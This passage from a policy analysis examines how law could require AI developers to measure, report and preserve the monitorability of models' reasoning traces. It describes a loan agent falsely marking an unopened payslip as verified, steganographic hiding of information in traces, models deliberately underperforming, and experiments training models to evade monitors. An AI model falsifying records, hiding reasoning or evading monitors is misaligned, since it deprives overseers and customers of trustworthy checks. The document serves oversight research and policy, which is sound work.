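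A single explainability requirement works well for keeping records and providing access to them, but less well for deciding how to use them. An applicant needs a few sentences about one decision, while an overseer needs to know how often a monitor catches misconduct, which requires many cases with known answers. Better explanation letters to applicants wouldn't provide that figure, and an authority that received only the letters might not realise it was missing.

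The purposes can also conflict if a company publishes its traces as explanations and then trains its model to write traces that customers like. A broad duty could avoid these problems if it specified what each of the two readers must receive, but in practice it would then be two duties under one heading.

### Six questions for the existing rules

The explainability row doesn't cover what happens to the trace. The table below answers six questions about this for the rules already described. New York's RAISE Act has no column because it largely follows California's law.

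| Question | Explanation duties (GDPR, Article 86, US credit law) | AI Act rules for high-risk systems | EU code for frontier models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company keep the trace? | No | Only if a trace counts as an "event" | Not expressly, though companies must document information relevant to incidents | No |
| Must someone read it? | No | Only if the provider's instructions require it or oversight would be ineffective without it | No, but monitoring hidden traces is one of the listed methods | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
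| Must anyone measure monitorability? | No | No | In effect yes, if the decision to release the model relies on trace monitoring | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
| Must anyone report its loss? | No | No | Yes, to the AI Office, if the loss materially changes systemic risk | No, but the developer must not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk |
| May outsiders inspect the trace? | Authorities may in some cases; the applicant may have a right to parts of it | Authorities may, if it is in the logs | Independent evaluators may, "if available"; the Commission may under the AI Act | They have no right to |
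| May training degrade it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the developer may have to report the loss | Yes |

The explanation duties barely cover traces because they exist for a different purpose. The EU code covers the most, but it applies only to a small group of developers, and most of its answers in the table are conditional. The rules for high-risk systems matter most to the lender, and their answers depend on an undefined word or on the provider's own instructions. No rule in the table forbids training that makes traces less informative.

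### Are general risk duties enough?

A "no" in the table isn't necessarily a mistake. Legislators could require companies to manage the risks of their AI systems but let them choose how. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take this view of guidelines for banks, which they say don't need to be specific to a technology as long as authorities update them regularly.

Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Their requirements on oversight and risk management take effect a year later. Fintech News Singapore reports that the regulator chose a principles-based approach so that institutions could apply the guidelines proportionately as AI evolves. A related framework, SAFR,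 suggests how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a human, and what to record when an agent makes a consequential decision.

The payslip case supports general duties. The lender could catch the false entries cheaply by searching its action log, and a general duty to prevent false records would let it do that. A duty to read traces would make it pay for a monitor that might catch fewer false entries.

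But a company can't manage a risk it doesn't know about. If the supplier of a hosted model releases a version that writes down less of its reasoning, the lender sees at most a shorter summary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by UK regulators in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used because other companies had supplied the models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms that a third-party model they don't fully understand is not fit for purpose, which would probably rule out every hosted language model if applied literally.

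Specific duties therefore make sense for model developers, because only they can measure some of these changes. Deployers such as the lender can then work under general duties, provided developers tell them what has changed.

### Publishing how monitorable a model is

The most detailed proposal for developers would fill the gaps on measuring and reporting. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, proposed that developers report four indicators and give outsiders access to traces. In a revised version from November, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman treat access as a fifth indicator and also ask for details of the model's basic architecture, because a model may keep writing a trace after it no longer needs one. Bearman works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

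Davies and Bearman also examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three companies received the same marks:

| Indicator | What it is meant to show | What the developer would disclose | Result for all three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Whether the model still needs its trace | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders only | Partial |
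| Naturalness | Whether a person can read the trace | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, for each type of task | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the trace reflects the actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of test, before and after the later stages of training | Partial |
| Detection | Whether the monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
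| Uplift | How much the trace helps the monitor | Results with actions only, with the trace only, and with both | Full |

The indicators are ordered so that later ones depend on earlier ones. A trace has to exist before anyone can read it, and a monitor has to be able to catch harmful behaviour before anyone can say how much the trace helped. If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest in the order shows where monitoring first failed.

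Faithfulness can fail in different ways, so it needs several tests. Besides hint experiments and tests that remove or change steps, Davies and Bearman suggest a test for steganography, which here means hiding information in the choice or order of words. Researchers reword the trace while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse on the task, the original wording must have carried information that a reader couldn't see.

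Uplift can be negative. When UK AISI had one version of Astra monitor another, the share of violations it caught was 32 percentage points lower with access to the trace. A company that knew this would not give that monitor the trace before finding out why.

Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each one from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a method for measuring it existed, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely developers were to publish it. They took the best candidate for each condition in the chain. Naturalness tied with the length and coverage of the trace at 18 out of 25, and they preferred it because it measures readability directly. They call the exact rankings indicative because only two people assigned the scores, although about ten other researchers commented on the highest-scoring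 candidates.

Davies and Bearman conclude from their audit that no developer reports the full set of indicators. They argue that full reporting is feasible because each indicator has been reported by at least one developer, but their marks only partly support this. A "partial" mark typically means that a company reported on a single area or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a safety report, or gave a summary instead of the raw data. No company has therefore shown that it can fully report the four indicators other than uplift. The uplift figures are also hard to compare, because the companies use different tasks, conditions and metrics.

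The detection indicator is also flawed because it counts the harmful behaviour a monitor misses but not its false alarms. A monitor that flagged every trace would get a perfect score. The g-mean² metric from Guan and colleagues avoids this problem, and developers could easily publish their monitors' false-alarm rates too.

A developer might also train its model to do well on a published test without making it easier to monitor. To reduce this risk, Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but not which tests they should use. They add that manipulating one indicator would probably make a company's results inconsistent. But letting developers choose their tests makes their results harder to compare, and Davies and Bearman themselves complain about the lack of standard methods. Independent evaluators with access to the traces could run the same private tests on every company's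 models. This would make the results comparable without telling developers what to train for.

Publishing bad results doesn't oblige a company to improve them. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability, drew considerable scrutiny, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Voluntary reporting also lets a company avoid embarrassment by measuring nothing. A legal duty to measure and report would remove that advantage.

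Even complete reporting would not ensure that anyone reads the traces of a particular system. Davies and Bearman leave aside whether monitors cover all the relevant activity. A developer could publish excellent results for a monitor that the lender does not have.

### Tracking changes in architecture

A change in a model's design could make its traces less informative before any monitor misses anything. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report how much reasoning their designs allow a model to do without writing it down. It suggests using opaque serial depth, a Google DeepMind measure of the longest series of computing steps a model can complete without producing something readable, such as a written token.

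As a simplified example, a result in a Transformer with 80 layers can pass through about 80 layers before the model has to write it down. If the model runs through the same layers four times for each token, the result can pass through about 320, so the opaque serial depth is roughly four times as great. Redwood suggests that companies could state the depth as a multiple of a publicly available model's depth. They could then publish "four times as deep" without revealing how many layers their own model has.

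The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Including prototypes matters because a design is easier to abandon early. Outsiders wouldn't have to see the design to verify the reports. Redwood Research thinks that interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements to the assessor could be enough.

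Depth shows only what a design makes possible. A model with a deep design might still write out its reasoning, and the loan agent could make its false entry even if its design were shallow. So Redwood also wants companies to share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and to let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments.

In one such experiment, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must complete without a monitor noticing. For the loan agent, the side task could be to record a payslip it never opened as verified. Researchers would first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve their instructions, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. They need the training because a model that only gets instructions might deliberately do badly. The more often the monitor prevents the model from completing the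 side task unnoticed, the more monitorable the model is.

Companies would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood acknowledges that this would mean sharing some intellectual property, but considers the public interest more important. Its proposal would fill the gaps in measurement, reporting and outside inspection for developers, and cover internal models. Like the disclosure indicators, it would not require a deployer to keep or read anything.

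### Can a law protect traces from training?

The disclosure indicators don't settle whether training may degrade the trace. Tests before and after the later stages of training could show that something had gone wrong, but not what. Davies and Bearman chose to measure monitorability instead of its causes because companies are reluctant to disclose how they trained their models, and outsiders often can't check.

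The most obvious rule would forbid graders to reward or penalise the content of traces. This would write into law the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation not to train traces to look nice. A company could obey the ban and still end up with a model whose traces are of little use to a monitor, because monitorability can suffer even when graders ignore the trace. One possible cause is spillover from rewarded answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another, reward misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what the developer wants. A strict ban would also prevent developers from rewarding good reasoning steps.

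Davies and Bearman summarise a proposal by Shah and Dragan that would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability. This rule wouldn't need to list every cause of a reduction. But regulators would need an agreed measure of monitorability and a limit on how far it may drop, and neither exists yet. Until they do, regulators can more easily enforce a duty to report a loss of monitorability than a duty to prevent one.

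### The costs and risks of a mandate

How strict the rules need to be depends partly on how expensive it is to keep a model monitorable. In 2025, Delaney, Guest and Araujo described a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Everyone might benefit if developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but a company that did so alone could lose customers to a competitor whose model reached similar results more cheaply without reasoning in human language.

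One paper discusses voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, each of which would need some way to verify compliance. The choice among them depends on the "monitorability tax", which the paper defines as the overall cost to developers compared with the benefit to society. Companies might keep a voluntary agreement if the cost is low, but would be tempted to break it if the cost is high. A law in a single country might then only move development elsewhere.

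Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers look for ways to monitor and control future architectures. The last recommendation allows for the possibility that readable traces will disappear despite the other two efforts.

That possibility is also an argument against a strict mandate. The Frontier Model Forum calls trace monitoring a fragile capability that future design choices could easily destroy, and recommends using it alongside other methods. If a law required companies to read traces, they might have to continue long after the traces stopped revealing anything. That could use up money that would protect people better if spent elsewhere, and customers might trust a safeguard that no longer worked.

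Legislators could try to avoid this by ending the duty when uplift falls close to zero. Davies and Bearman agree that people should then reconsider how much effort to put into preserving traces. But uplift can fall either because monitors have become better at judging actions alone or because the traces have become too poor to help. In the second case, a developer could escape the duty by letting its traces deteriorate. The duty should therefore end only if monitors catch at least as much misconduct without the trace as they previously did with it.

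One author of the 2025 IAPS report concedes that rules could also backfire. If a government ban on architectures that reason without words collapsed after a few years, companies could apply all the computing power they had built up in the meantime to those designs, and capabilities might jump suddenly and dangerously. He also sees a benefit in delay, because researchers would have several more years to study AI systems whose reasoning they could partly read. He is undecided about which effect would be larger.

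This objection applies to restrictions on architecture, but much less to duties to measure and report. Korbak similarly thinks most policy interventions in this area involve complex trade-offs, but sees no significant downside to developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions about training and release.

On balance, these arguments favour requiring developers to measure monitorability, report any material loss of it and let qualified outsiders check the results, while leaving developers free to choose their architecture and monitoring methods. These duties would not stop a company from releasing a model like Astra or make the lender read any traces. But if customers also received the reports, the lender would learn that a new version of its agent's model was harder to monitor, and could retest its own monitor before relying on it.
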